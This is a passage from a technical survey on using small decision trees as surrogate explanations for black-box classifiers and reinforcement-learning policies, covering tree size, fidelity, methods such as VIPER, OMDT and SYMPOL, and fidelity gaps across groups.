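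For readers who look up single cases, the average path length is more informative than either count. Piltaver and colleagues recommend putting the most common cases near the top. For example, a balanced tree with seven two-way splits has three splits on every path. In a lopsided tree with seven splits, where each split has a leaf on one side, the longest path has seven. But if 60% of cases reach a leaf after the first split, 20% after the second and 10% after the third, the average is below two. The lopsided tree is quicker for most lookups, although someone who wants to understand the whole model must learn eight rules with either tree.

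### Whether any study supports a particular number

Bastani and colleagues tested larger trees on 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. One tree, for the diabetes forest, had 31 nodes, 15 of them splits. The students answered five questions about it and five matching questions about a much shorter rule list, in which each rule applies only if all the earlier ones fail. For example, they had to identify which group of patients a hospital should target with a programme to help people quit smoking. They answered significantly more accurately with the tree. When a question required them to work out which part of the model applied to certain patients, 91% got it right with the tree and 65% with the rule list.

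The students also used a tree with seven splits for the pole-balancing controller. They did at least as well with it as with a decision set, though the difference was not significant. The study shows that readers with this training can use a tree with 15 splits, but not how much harder that is than using one with seven, because the two trees explained different models and came with different questions.

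Training matters, however. In Piltaver and colleagues' hardest task, data-mining experts answered 89% of questions correctly and students answered 64%. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues tested business students who had never used any of the formats compared in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). The students classified cases, checked statements against a model, and decided whether two models were equivalent. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the results favoured decision tables in which exactly one entry applies to each case. A reader new to trees may therefore do better with the same rules in a table.

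Some people need to remember a tree and apply it without looking at it. A tree with more rules carries more knowledge but is harder to take in. Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, used trees to teach people to recognise cases of suspected cancer that need further tests. They found that people's comprehension was related to the characteristics of the tree, trained a model to predict comprehension, and used the predictions to choose which tree to teach. In a further experiment on Crohn's disease, choosing the tree this way significantly improved people's understanding and classifications.

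None of these studies identifies a number of splits above which people can no longer understand a tree. The trees in the animal survey had at most 11 leaves, and on average participants rated every tree as easier than "difficult to comprehend". The limit may be much lower when people browse a model freely. *DeforestVis* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2023) reports that users of an earlier tool for exploring surrogate rules almost always examined at most two conditions at a time. The ontology experiments by Confalonieri and colleagues also showed that size isn't the only influence on understanding. The evidence supports keeping trees small and paths short, but a rule such as "no more than seven splits" is a convention.

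### Models with no good small tree

Suppose a model receives four bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1, a function called parity. All 16 inputs are equally likely, and each split in the tree tests one bit.

If a path has tested only three bits, the fourth is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and changing it changes the output. The leaf at the end of that path is therefore right on exactly half of its inputs. The same is true if the path has tested fewer than three bits. Only a leaf below tests of all four bits receives a single input and can always be right. If $k$ leaves are of this kind, the best possible fidelity is

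$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{k}{16}.$$

It takes four splits in a row to test all four bits, and the last of these has two leaves below it. A tree with four splits can thus have at most $k = 2$, which gives a fidelity of 9/16, or 56.25%. For 100%, all 16 inputs need their own leaf, so the tree must be complete, with 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 splits. Between these sizes, the best trees share as many of their upper splits as possible:

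| Splits allowed | Best fidelity |
|---:|---:|
| 0 to 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 56.25% |
| 5 or 6 | 62.5% |
| 7 | 68.75% |
| 8 to 10 | 75% |
| 11 | 81.25% |
| 12 or 13 | 87.5% |
| 14 | 93.75% |
| 15 | 100% |

The first three splits do not improve fidelity, so someone who kept adding splits only while each one helped would stop at a single leaf. With ten bits, an exact tree needs 1,023 splits, and the best tree with 15 splits has a fidelity of 50.4%. As with the balance scale, a better feature solves the problem, because one split is enough if the user supplies a test for whether the number of ones is odd.

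Parity is an extreme case, but a more ordinary task can also require an enormous tree. Le and Weber (2026), in *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization*, consider the task of deciding whether a network of $n$ points has a path from point 1 to point $n$ of at most two steps. A computer can do this quickly by checking the direct link and each of the $n - 2$ possible stops, but Le and Weber show that the size of a decision tree for the task must grow faster than any polynomial in $n$.

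To see why, one can look at the $2^{n-2}$ networks that have no direct link and exactly one of the two necessary links at each stop. The answer for all of them is no. To rule out a stop, a path in the tree has to test the link that is missing there. Any two of these networks have different links missing at some stop, so they can't share a leaf. The tree therefore needs at least $2^{n-2}$ leaves, which is over a million for 22 points.

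Knowing that an exact tree would be huge isn't enough to judge how well a small one can do. If each possible link is present with probability 1/2, then 99.8% of networks with 22 points have a route, so a single leaf that always outputs "yes" has a fidelity of 99.8%. Only the last 0.2 percentage points require a huge tree. Parity, by contrast, is hard even to approximate with a small tree.

### Curves of fidelity against size

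The balance scale, with its raw inputs cut into thirds, gives a very different curve from parity. The first split achieves nearly half of the greatest improvement over a single leaf that a tree of any size could achieve, and five splits achieve about 70%.

The curve of fidelity against size depends partly on how the trees were fitted. Bastani and colleagues plotted held-out fidelity against the number of nodes for the diabetes forest and the pole-balancing controller, taking medians over 20 random divisions of the data. Their trees were more faithful than those from CART and the born-again method at every size. They attribute this to active sampling, which doesn't run short of inputs at the lower levels of a large tree. A curve can therefore level off because the fitting program lacks data, even though more faithful trees of the same size exist.

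### What happens without a cap

Without a limit on size, one can look for a tree that matches the model exactly. For example, Vidal and Schiffer's method finds the smallest tree equivalent to a random forest.

Even a simple forest can need a large tree. Suppose that a forest has nine trees with one split each, every split tests a different yes-or-no feature, and the majority decides the output. The forest has nine splits in total. A single tree must go on testing features until five votes agree, which takes 251 splits. Changing the order of the tests doesn't help, because the features are interchangeable. One can get a smaller tree by taking the majority of only some of the features. If all combinations of the nine are equally likely, the results are:

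| Features that vote | Splits in a single tree | Fidelity to the forest |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 63.7% |
| 3 | 5 | 71.5% |
| 5 | 19 | 78.5% |
| 7 | 69 | 86.3% |
| 9 | 251 | 100% |

Other trees of the same sizes might do slightly better, but any exact tree needs 251 splits.

DeforestVis, a tool by Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, avoids this growth by leaving the vote as it is. It explains a model with a weighted vote of one-split trees, called stumps, and the user can add stumps until the fidelity is high enough. Each stump is easy to read, but the reader has to add up the weights to find the output. The vote also cannot reproduce the exclusive-or of two inputs, because each stump tests only one.

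Sokol and Flach give a general upper limit on the number of leaves a tree needs when the features are yes-or-no. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ possible inputs, and a tree with one leaf for each can match the model on all of them. For some models, including parity, no smaller tree can. Sokol and Flach's photograph has 11 segments, each either visible or hidden, so a complete tree for it would have $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ leaves.

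For smaller trees, the program LIMEtree provides a narrower guarantee, that the tree is exactly right for one picture per leaf. For each leaf, it finds the version of the picture that reaches the leaf with the fewest hidden segments, runs the network on that version, and writes the resulting probabilities into the leaf. In another example, a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball has eight segments and the displayed tree has four leaves, so the guarantee covers 4 of the 256 possible pictures. Changing the leaf values can also make the tree less accurate on other pictures, because each leaf previously held the average of the network's probabilities for the sampled pictures that reached it, and no other single value has a lower squared error on those pictures.

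Sokol and Flach argue that a large tree is still useful if people query it instead of reading it. They queried a complete tree for the tennis-ball photograph to find the smallest sets of visible segments that still produce the answer "tennis ball". The query returned two pairs of segments, which are easy to understand even though the tree is not.

### Following one path without building the tree

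If people see only one path at a time, nobody needs to write out the others. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, turn this into a method for models whose surrogate tree would be too large to build. To explain the model's output for one input, their program does the following:

1. Start at the top of the imagined tree, with no features fixed.
2. Query the model to work out which feature the tree would test at this point. The rule is to choose the feature that does most to make the output stable when other features change at random.
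3. Fix that feature at the value it has in the input, and repeat the previous step until the path reaches a leaf.
4. Draw random inputs that share all the fixed values, and check that the model nearly always gives the same output for them.

The result is a list of features that practically settles the output, which they call a certificate. A set of features $C$ is an ε-error certificate for an input $x$ if

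$$\Pr_y[f(y) \ne f(x) \mid y \text{ agrees with } x \text{ on } C] \le \epsilon.$$

The work depends on the depth of the tree, not its size. A complete tree of depth 20 has more than a million splits, but a path through it has 20. The tree for the forest of nine stumps has 251 splits, but five votes that agree are enough to determine any output. In the network of 22 points, two links are enough to show that a route exists. The method can't shorten explanations for parity, because parity always depends on every bit.

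A path is a reliable explanation only if the imagined tree is close to the model. The path is an ε-error certificate on at least a share $1 - \delta$ of inputs if the tree and the model disagree on at most $\epsilon\delta/2$ of inputs. With ε and δ both at 0.1, this means a fidelity of at least 99.5%. Few readable trees reach that, but the imagined tree can be as large as necessary because nobody has to read it.

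Blanc and colleagues prove that if short certificates exist for the model on average, their program finds reasonably short ones for most inputs, however many irrelevant features there are. The length of these certificates is bounded by a polynomial in the average length, 1/ε and 1/δ, so they could still be much longer than the shortest possible. The proof assumes that features are yes-or-no and that all combinations of them are equally likely, which is rarely true of real data.

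Unlike separate local explanations, the paths all come from one tree, so they are consistent with one another. The program can also show the tree's top few levels as an overview. But a reader who has seen the paths for ten inputs has learned little about inputs that branch off from those paths early. Someone who has to approve a model for general use needs a view of the whole model, so a small tree with known gaps may be more useful to them.

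### A procedure for choosing B

A practical way to choose B is to fit the best tree for every budget, from zero up to the largest that anyone would read, and measure them all on the same held-out queries. Here is a made-up result for a monitor that raises an alert on 200 of 2,000 inputs:

| Splits | Fidelity | Alerts matched, out of 200 | Non-alerts matched, out of 1,800 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 90.0% | 0 | 1,800 |
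| 1 | 91.0% | 60 | 1,760 |
| 2 | 94.0% | 130 | 1,750 |
| 3 | 94.2% | 132 | 1,752 |
| 4 | 96.5% | 176 | 1,754 |
| 5 | 96.7% | 178 | 1,756 |
| 6 | 96.6% | 179 | 1,753 |

The constant prediction in the first row already has a fidelity of 90%, so 91% for one split is a poor result. A useful figure is the share of the constant's disagreements that a tree removes:

$$\frac{\mathrm{fid}(T) - \mathrm{fid}(T_0)}{1 - \mathrm{fid}(T_0)},$$

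where $T_0$ is the single leaf. The tree with two splits removes 40% of them, and the tree with four removes 65%.

The third split adds almost nothing, but the fourth adds 2.3 points. As parity also shows, a flat stretch doesn't mean the curve has reached its limit. After four splits, the differences are at most four inputs out of 2,000, too few to justify another question for the reader. The candidates are therefore two splits and four.

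The user should then check where the remaining disagreements fall. The tree with four splits disagrees with the monitor on 70 inputs. Suppose 40 of these are in one leaf that receives 100 inputs. The tree then matches the monitor on only 60% of the inputs in that leaf, which matters a great deal if the leaf covers, say, landings in fog.

The user has options other than raising B. The best tree with five splits could have used its extra split in that leaf, yet it gained only four matches overall. The user can try a much larger tree to see whether the disagreements there disappear. If they do, the monitor follows a complicated rule in that region, and a separate small tree for those inputs may be clearer than a larger tree for all inputs. If they don't, the features probably can't separate the cases, and the user needs a new feature.

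The choice depends on the readers. If they will look up single cases, a limit of four splits is easy to justify, especially if most inputs reach a leaf early. If they have to memorize the rules, two splits may be better, and a short test with a few readers would be more informative than any general rule about size. If even the largest readable tree barely improves on the constant prediction, no choice of limit will produce a useful explanation with those features. Once B is chosen, the reported fidelity should be measured on a fresh set of queries.

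## What changes when the black box is a policy that acts over time?

A policy controls an agent, so its outputs, unlike a classifier's, help determine which inputs it gets next. At each step, the policy maps the agent's state, such as a robot's position and speed, to an action. The action leads to a new state and may earn a reward. The return is the total reward over a whole run. Many tasks use a discounted return, in which a reward counts for less the later it arrives.

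A surrogate tree for a policy tests features of the state and has an action in each leaf. Its fidelity is the share of states in which it gives the same action as the original policy. Another measure is the return the agent earns when the tree controls it, and the two measures can differ greatly.

### A corridor with one crucial turn

Imagine a corridor of 100 cells, numbered from the left. The agent starts in cell 50 and can go left, go right or try to open a door. The only door is in cell 1, and it leads to a prize worth 100. Walking out of the left end of the corridor earns nothing, and walking out of the right end earns 99. All three exits end the run. The original policy opens the door in cell 1 and goes left everywhere else. Here are four possible trees, with fidelity measured over all 100 cells equally:

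| Tree | Fidelity | Return |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always go left | 99% | 0 |
| Always go right | 0% | 99 |
| Always try the door | 1% | 0 |
| Open the door in cell 1, otherwise go left | 100% | 100 |

An agent that follows the first tree walks past the door and never gets the prize, even though the tree chooses the same action as the policy in 99 cells. The second tree doesn't match the policy in any cell, but following it loses only one point.

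An identity that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, prove shows what fidelity leaves out. Let V(s) be the return that the original policy $f$ collects from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) the return if the agent takes action a first and follows $f$ after that. The difference between them is the cost of one deviation. If the tree $T$ passes through states $s_1, s_2, \dots$ on its own run, then

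$$\mathrm{return}(f) - \mathrm{return}(T) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(V(s_t) - Q(s_t, T(s_t))\big)\Big].$$

The value V is 100 in every cell. Always going left loses no value until cell 1, where it loses 100. Always going right loses none before cell 100, because the original policy could still turn round and walk back to the door. In cell 100 it loses 1. Fidelity counts disagreements without weighting them by the value lost, and it may count them in states other than those the tree visits.

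Bastani and colleagues analyse a similar corridor of any length. As the corridor gets longer, the left-going policy's share of wrong actions shrinks towards zero, but it still loses the entire return. The right-going policy takes the wrong action at nearly every step but always loses less than one point.

### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar states

Suppose a policy steers a taxiing aircraft so well that the plane never strays more than 0.5 m from the centreline. Recordings of those runs include no planes further out, so a tree fitted to them has no training data for those positions. If the tree steers wrongly once and the plane drifts to 2 m, the plane's state falls in a leaf whose action suits planes near the centreline, which may take it further off. Testing the tree on held-out states from the original policy's runs can't detect this problem, because those states don't include such planes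 either. Even with only a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, 63% of 100-step runs contain at least one.

The usual remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011. It works as follows:

1. Run the original policy, record the states it visits and its action in each, and fit a tree to them.
2. Let the tree control the agent and record the states that it reaches.
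3. Ask the original policy what it would do in those states.
4. Add the new states and actions to all the earlier ones, fit a new tree, and go back to step 2.

In the aircraft example, the second round supplies planes that have drifted to 2 m, along with the action that would bring them back. The program must be able to query the policy in any state it selects, so recordings of the original policy aren't enough. It also needs a simulator, or some other place where a bad tree can do no harm.

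DAgger corrects the set of states the tree learns from, but it gives every disagreement with the policy equal weight. If the tree were allowed no splits, DAgger would still return "always go left" for the corridor, because that action is correct in almost every state.

### VIPER

Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER to concentrate on the states where mistakes are expensive. It gives each state a weight, the difference between following the original policy and taking the worst available action first:

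$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a).$$

When a cart is balancing a pole that is upright, the best action might lead to a return of 200 and the worst to 199, which gives a weight of 1. When the pole leans badly, the returns might be 180 and 5, which gives a weight of 175.

VIPER collects states as DAgger does, but before fitting each tree it draws a new sample from the collected data, with probabilities proportional to the weights. If 950 collected states have weight 1 and 50 have weight 175, the 50 critical states make up about 90% of the new sample. CART then fits a tree to it. After a set number of rounds (80 for the game Pong, with ten runs in each), VIPER compares all the trees it has grown and returns the best one, which isn't necessarily the last.

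Bastani and colleagues prove a bound on the return lost by the weighted method, but the proof doesn't cover CART because it assumes a different kind of learning program. VIPER is therefore a heuristic when used with trees. It also needs the original policy's Q-values, which a bare black box doesn't provide. If the policy outputs probabilities for its actions, VIPER uses their logarithms instead. If the policy reveals only its chosen action, one could estimate Q by taking each action once in simulation and then letting the original policy finish the run.

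The weight depends on the worst action, even if the tree would never take it. In the corridor above, the weight is 100 in cell 1, 1 in cell 100 and 0 elsewhere, so it singles out the crucial turn. But in the version that Bastani and colleagues analyse, trying an unavailable action ends the run. The worst action then loses everything in nearly every cell, so the weights are almost equal and resampling hardly changes the data.

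The table gives their results, with node counts converted to splits:

| Task | Splits | Tree's return | Original's return |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cart-pole | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 15 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 384 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 4,878 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three trees earn the highest possible return. Cart-pole is the pole-balancing task from the 2017 work on tree extraction, here in a version where the cart also has to move right. The inputs for Atari Pong are positions and speeds that a program reads off the screen, not raw pixels.

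DAgger without weights needed much larger trees than VIPER for the same return. To reach 20 points in Atari Pong, the smallest DAgger tree had 1,729 splits and the smallest VIPER tree had 63. Reaching 21 points took VIPER another 321 splits, for a total of 384. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a computer can verify, and 384 splits is small for that purpose. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that trees this deep aren't interpretable to a reader, because nobody can work through them by hand.

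### Searching for the tree with the highest return

The best tree with no splits for the corridor is "always go right". An imitation method can't find it, because the original policy never goes right, so no training example has that label. To find it, a program has to maximise the return directly.

Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, do this with an integer program called OMDT. A Markov decision process is a full description of a task: its states and actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. The main unknown, $x_{s,a}$, is the discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The solver maximises the total reward that these visits earn, subject to

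$$\sum_a x_{s,a} = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a} P(s \mid s', a)\, x_{s',a}$$

for every state s. Here $p_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in s and γ is the discount factor, so the equation makes the visits to a state equal the starts there plus the arrivals from elsewhere. Further constraints describe a tree of limited depth, much as in integer programs for classifiers, and allow $x_{s,a}$ to be positive only if the leaf that s reaches outputs a. The program thus works out where each candidate tree would take the agent, so neither unfamiliar states nor unequal costs need a separate remedy.

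Vos and Verwer compared OMDT with VIPER on 13 tasks. Both had to return trees of depth 3, which have at most seven splits, and VIPER imitated an optimal policy of unlimited size. Returns are on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 an optimal one. Six of the tasks show the range of results:

| Task | States | VIPER | OMDT, 5 minutes | OMDT, 2 hours | Time to prove optimality |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
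| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 2 s |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.68 | over 2 h |
| Inventory | 101 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 2,533 s |
| Exclusive-or | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50 s |
| Tiger and antelope | 626 | −0.10 | −0.17 | 0.52 | over 2 h |
| Noughts and crosses | 2,424 | 0.80 | −0.06 | 0.43 | over 2 h |

After two hours, OMDT had a better tree than VIPER on eight of the 13 tasks, tied on three and did worse on two. VIPER usually took just under 40 minutes. On eight tasks, a tree with at most seven splits came close to the return of the unrestricted optimal policy.

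The large frozen lake shows how imitation can waste a small tree's leaves. The agent has to cross slippery ice without falling into holes. The optimal policy often passes through the right-hand part of the lake, so VIPER used some of its tree's few leaves to copy the actions there. But the tree couldn't guide the agent there well enough, and the agent fell into holes on the left that those leaves might have helped it avoid.

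The comparison doesn't isolate imitation as the cause, though, because VIPER fits its trees greedily while OMDT searches exactly. Greedy growth is known to fail on exclusive-or whatever the objective. An exact search for the tree that best imitates the policy would show how much of the gap comes from imitation and how much from greedy fitting, but Vos and Verwer didn't include one.

### Larger tasks

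OMDT has unknowns for every state, which makes it slow on large tasks. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025), in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, avoid putting the whole problem into one integer program. Their program, dtPAYNT, starts with the set of all trees of a given depth and repeats these steps:

1. In each state, list every action that at least one tree in the set would take there. Find the best policy that uses only these actions. This is quick, and no tree in the set can have a higher return.
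2. If that return is no better than the best tree found so far, discard the whole set.
3. Otherwise, ask a logic solver whether a single tree in the set produces this policy. If so, it is the best tree in the set.
4. If not, divide the set in two, for example by restricting the threshold of one split, and treat each half the same way.

One example is a maze in which the agent slips 10% of the time. The optimal policy takes 12.8 steps on average to reach the exit, and a tree needs a depth of 4 to express it. The best tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps, so halving the depth adds half a step to the average.

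Andriushchenko and colleagues ran dtPAYNT and OMDT on 21 tasks at every depth from 1 to 8, with 20 minutes per run. The two did about equally well on the smaller tasks. On the larger ones, with up to 10,000 states, OMDT never found a better tree than dtPAYNT. On several of these, OMDT's tree was hardly better than a single leaf, while dtPAYNT's came within 1% of the optimum. Both programs usually ran out of time before proving that their tree was the best.

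dtPAYNT can also shrink an existing tree by replacing one subtree at a time. For a task with 1.5 million states, it had failed to find a good small tree from scratch. dtControl, a program that copies a given policy exactly, had produced a tree with 236 splits for the same task. In half an hour, dtPAYNT cut that tree to 22 splits, and the smaller tree achieved 99% of the optimal return.

*SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach to larger tasks. It computes the value of every state under the current tree, then holds those values fixed and searches for the tree that chooses the best next actions according to them. It then repeats both steps with the new tree. Fixing the values makes the states independent of one another, so the search has to branch only over the tree's splits and leaves.

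Xiong and colleagues gave SPOT and OMDT an hour each on nine tasks, with trees of depth 3. SPOT had the higher return on five tasks and OMDT on four. When SPOT started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes, it did better than OMDT on five tasks, tied on one and did worse on three. They describe this second version as consistently better, which overstates the result. On a model of the FireWire protocol, this version raised the normalised return from 0.05 to 0.64. On another network protocol, a gain of 506% took the return only from 0.0005 to 0.0029, and on the tiger task the return fell from 0.81 to 0.65. SPOT's guarantee of reaching the optimum holds only if some permitted tree is an optimal policy, so it doesn't apply when the size limit lowers the best possible return.

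All three programs need the full description of the task. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) introduced SYMPOL, which needs only a simulator, in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*. It combines a standard method for training policies with the gradient training of hard splits described in Marton's 2026 thesis. A neural network estimates the value of each state during training, but the policy that acts is always a tree.

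Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL's trees with trees distilled from a neural network in DAgger's manner. In a separate test, VIPER did about as well as this distillation when the trees were small. Higher returns are better, including when they are negative:

| Task | SYMPOL | Distilled, depth 5 | Distilled, depth 8 | Neural network |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
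| Acrobot | −80 | −97 | −75 | −72 |
| Lunar lander | −57 | −197 | −150 | 241 |
| Mountain car | 94 | 97 | 96 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −1,251 | −854 | −191 |

After pruning, SYMPOL's trees averaged about 25 splits, compared with about 30 for the distilled trees at depth 5 and 145 at depth 8. Training SYMPOL took less than 30 seconds per million simulator steps, about as long as training a neural network. There is no proof that SYMPOL's trees are optimal, and 25 splits is more than most of the limits discussed for human readers. On lunar lander, every tree performed far worse than the network.

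### A good tree may describe another policy

These direct methods ignore what the original policy does, so they suit someone who wants to replace it rather than understand it. In the corridor, "always go right" earns 99 points but is wrong about what the original policy does in every cell.

Tasks often have many optimal policies, so equal returns don't show that two policies behave alike. Andriushchenko and colleagues found tasks where a tree of depth 2 is optimal, but the optimal policy computed by Storm, a standard program for analysing such tasks, doesn't fit into a tree of depth 5. The small tree explains how to do the task well, but it isn't an explanation of Storm's policy.

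A tree trained to imitate a policy can still make mistakes that the policy doesn't. VIPER's tree for simplified Pong earned a perfect return in 50 test runs, but a solver then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and can miss the ball. The neural network didn't make this mistake. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding a split at the top, then proved that the repaired tree never loses. A reader who took the first tree as a description of the network would have wrongly concluded that the network could miss the ball from that position too.

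Reading the tree in SYMPOL did reveal how the agent works, because the tree was the agent. In a grid world called DistShift, an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava, and during training the goal is always in the same corner. The tree checked for lava ahead and kept an empty square on the agent's left, which amounts to following the wall. It had no general rule for finding the goal. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. Retraining with random positions produced a tree that did look for the goal. They note that neural networks trained on the original task fail in the same way, but the tree is a separate policy, so one has to run the networks to learn that.

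A tree meant as an explanation needs one fidelity figure for the states that the original policy visits and another for those where a wrong action has serious consequences. If the tree's return is much lower than the original's, the tree has missed something important, but a similar return doesn't establish that it has captured the original's behaviour.

### What the actions do to the leaves

When the policy chooses among a few discrete actions, each leaf of the tree outputs one of them, just as a classifier's leaf outputs a label. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, so it can use at most eight different actions. This limit can have little effect on the return. The inventory task has 100 actions, one for each possible order size, yet a tree of depth 3 achieved the optimal return after rounding.

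In dtPAYNT, a leaf can output an action that is unavailable in some of the states it covers. In those states, the agent picks an available action at random, so the tree doesn't need splits just to separate states by which actions are available. For one task with a million states, a single leaf was optimal under this rule, while the tree dtControl built to reproduce another optimal policy exactly had 393,000 splits. Readers need to know the rule, though, because the leaf alone doesn't show what the agent will do.

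In continuous control, an action is one or more numbers, such as forces, so counting exact matches no longer works. If each leaf outputs a constant, the tree turns a smooth response into a staircase. Suppose a policy pushes with a force equal to twice the pole's angle, and the angle runs from −1 to 1. A tree with seven splits has eight steps, each covering a range of 0.5 in force, so its output can be off by up to 0.25. With four inputs that all matter, eight steps along each would take 8⁴ = 4,096 leaves. This helps explain why the half-cheetah tree is so large.

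A leaf can instead hold a linear function of the inputs, so a single leaf containing "force = 2 × angle" reproduces that policy exactly. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with one split and two linear leaves that earned the full 200 points on a version of cart-pole with continuous forces. As with oblique splits, the node budget doesn't count the coefficients. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* lists VIPER among the methods that work only with discrete actions. The published weighting does compare a list of actions, but the half-cheetah and cart-pole trees show that the general approach also works with continuous actions.

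SYMPOL keeps constant leaves. Each leaf holds an average action, and a separate number sets how much the agent's actions vary around it in training. In mountain car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, the tree amounts to a readable rule: accelerate in the direction the car is already moving, with a force that depends mostly on the car's position.

### From a path in the tree to a sentence

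Most people who work alongside a robot will never read its decision tree, so *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses the tree as an intermediate step. The method distils the agent's policy into a tree with DAgger, follows the path for the current state, and puts the tests on that path into a prompt, along with a description of the task and some worked examples. A language model then uses the prompt to write an explanation of the agent's action. The paper presents the method as needing only observed behaviour, although DAgger also has to obtain the agent's action in states that the tree reaches.

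In one task, an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims in a damaged building. Suppose the engineer walks east past visible rubble. This action alone doesn't show whether the engineer is exploring or going to clear rubble, but the tree's decision path can help. If the path tests only whether rooms are unexplored, the language model can infer that the engineer is exploring. If it tests for rubble, the engineer is probably going to clear some.

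Zhang and colleagues tested explanations on agents that followed hand-written rules, so they knew the true reasons for the agents' actions. A human expert checked 20 explanations of each kind. For engineer and medic agents that put exploration first, in states where the goal was ambiguous, GPT-4 correctly predicted the next action 90% of the time when given the decision path, 5% when given a sample of the agent's past states and actions instead, and 30% when given neither. For agents that put rescue first and were pursuing a short-term goal, the path made predictions worse. GPT-4 was correct 40% of the time with the path, compared with 75% with past behaviour and 65% with neither.

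A language model also ranked the explanations. It usually ranked those based on paths higher, but for the game Pacman it most often ranked GPT-4's explanations as the most correct when GPT-4 had no information about the agent's behaviour. GPT-4 and the other models that wrote explanations in these tests are now several generations old, so the error rates may not hold for current models.

In a user study, people predicted the agent's next actions more accurately with the path-based explanations, and found them as helpful as those written by a human expert. Participants also had trouble recognising invented facts. The language model can't verify that the agent uses the tests on the path in its prompt. If the tree reaches the right action through tests the agent doesn't use, the explanation will be fluent but wrong, and a reader without the tree can't check it.

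## When does a small tree with high fidelity mislead?

A reader who knows only that a tree has 95% fidelity doesn't know which 5% of inputs it disagrees with the model on, or whether it tests the features that the model uses. A second sample from the same model might also have produced a different tree.

### Disagreements concentrated in one group

Suppose that a black-box model decides 1,000 loan applications. Fifty come from self-employed people, who all happen to earn at least $4,000 a month. The model refuses all 50. It approves employees who earn at least $4,000 and refuses those who earn less. If the tree may have only one split, the best choice is income:

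| Applicants | Number | Model | Tree | Matches |
|---|---:|---|---|---:|
| Employees, $4,000 or more | 600 | approve | approve | 600 |
| Employees, under $4,000 | 350 | refuse | refuse | 350 |
| Self-employed | 50 | refuse | approve | 0 |

The tree matches the model on 95% of applicants overall but on none of the self-employed. Testing it on a fresh sample of applicants wouldn't reveal this failure, because overall fidelity would still be about 95%. Measuring fidelity leaf by leaf wouldn't raise much suspicion either, because the tree still matches the model on 600 of the 650 applicants (92%) in the upper leaf.

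A second split, on employment, would bring fidelity to 100%. But a split that only corrects one group can't raise fidelity by more than that group's share of the inputs. A search that penalizes each split by more than 5 points of fidelity will never make this one, and a search with a cap on tree size will make it only if no other split raises fidelity more.

If a tree has overall fidelity F and a group makes up a share p of the inputs, the group's fidelity is at least

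$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{1-F}{p}\right).$$

If a tree agrees with the black box on 95% of all inputs, its fidelity is at least 90% on any group that makes up half of the inputs and at least 50% on any group that makes up a tenth. On a group that makes up a twentieth, the tree could disagree with the black box on every input. Guaranteeing 90% fidelity on a group that small would take an overall fidelity of 99.5%.

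*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) introduced two measures of such gaps, which *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) also uses. The maximum fidelity gap is the largest difference between any group's fidelity and the average, which is 95 points in the loan example. The mean fidelity gap is the average difference between pairs of groups, which is 100 points in the same example. With many groups, the mean gap can be small even when one group's fidelity is very low. If nine groups have 100% fidelity and a tenth has none, only 9 of the 45 pairs differ, so the mean gap is 20 points.

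The 2022 paper also proves how errors in imitation affect judgements about fairness. Write 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse", and let gap(f) be the model's approval rate in group 1 minus its rate in group 0. For a tree T,

$$\mathrm{gap}(T) - \mathrm{gap}(f) = \mathbb{E}[T(x) - f(x) \mid \text{group 1}] - \mathbb{E}[T(x) - f(x) \mid \text{group 0}].$$

The loan model approves none of the self-employed and 63% of employees, a gap of −63 percentage points. The tree approves all of the self-employed and 63% of employees, a gap of +37 points. Someone who judged the model by the tree would wrongly think that the model favours the self-employed.

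Errors in opposite directions cancel in this formula. Suppose the model had instead approved 25 of the 50 self-employed applicants. A tree that refused 10 of those 25 and approved 10 of the other 25 would match the model's approval rate for the group, but its fidelity on the group would be only 60%. Approval rates and fidelity therefore need separate checks.

The simplest remedy is to query the model more often about small groups. A random sample of 1,000 includes about 50 members of a group that makes up 5% of the population. If the tree matches the model on 80% of them, the margin of error is about 11 points. Using 500 queries within the group reduces it to 3.5 points.

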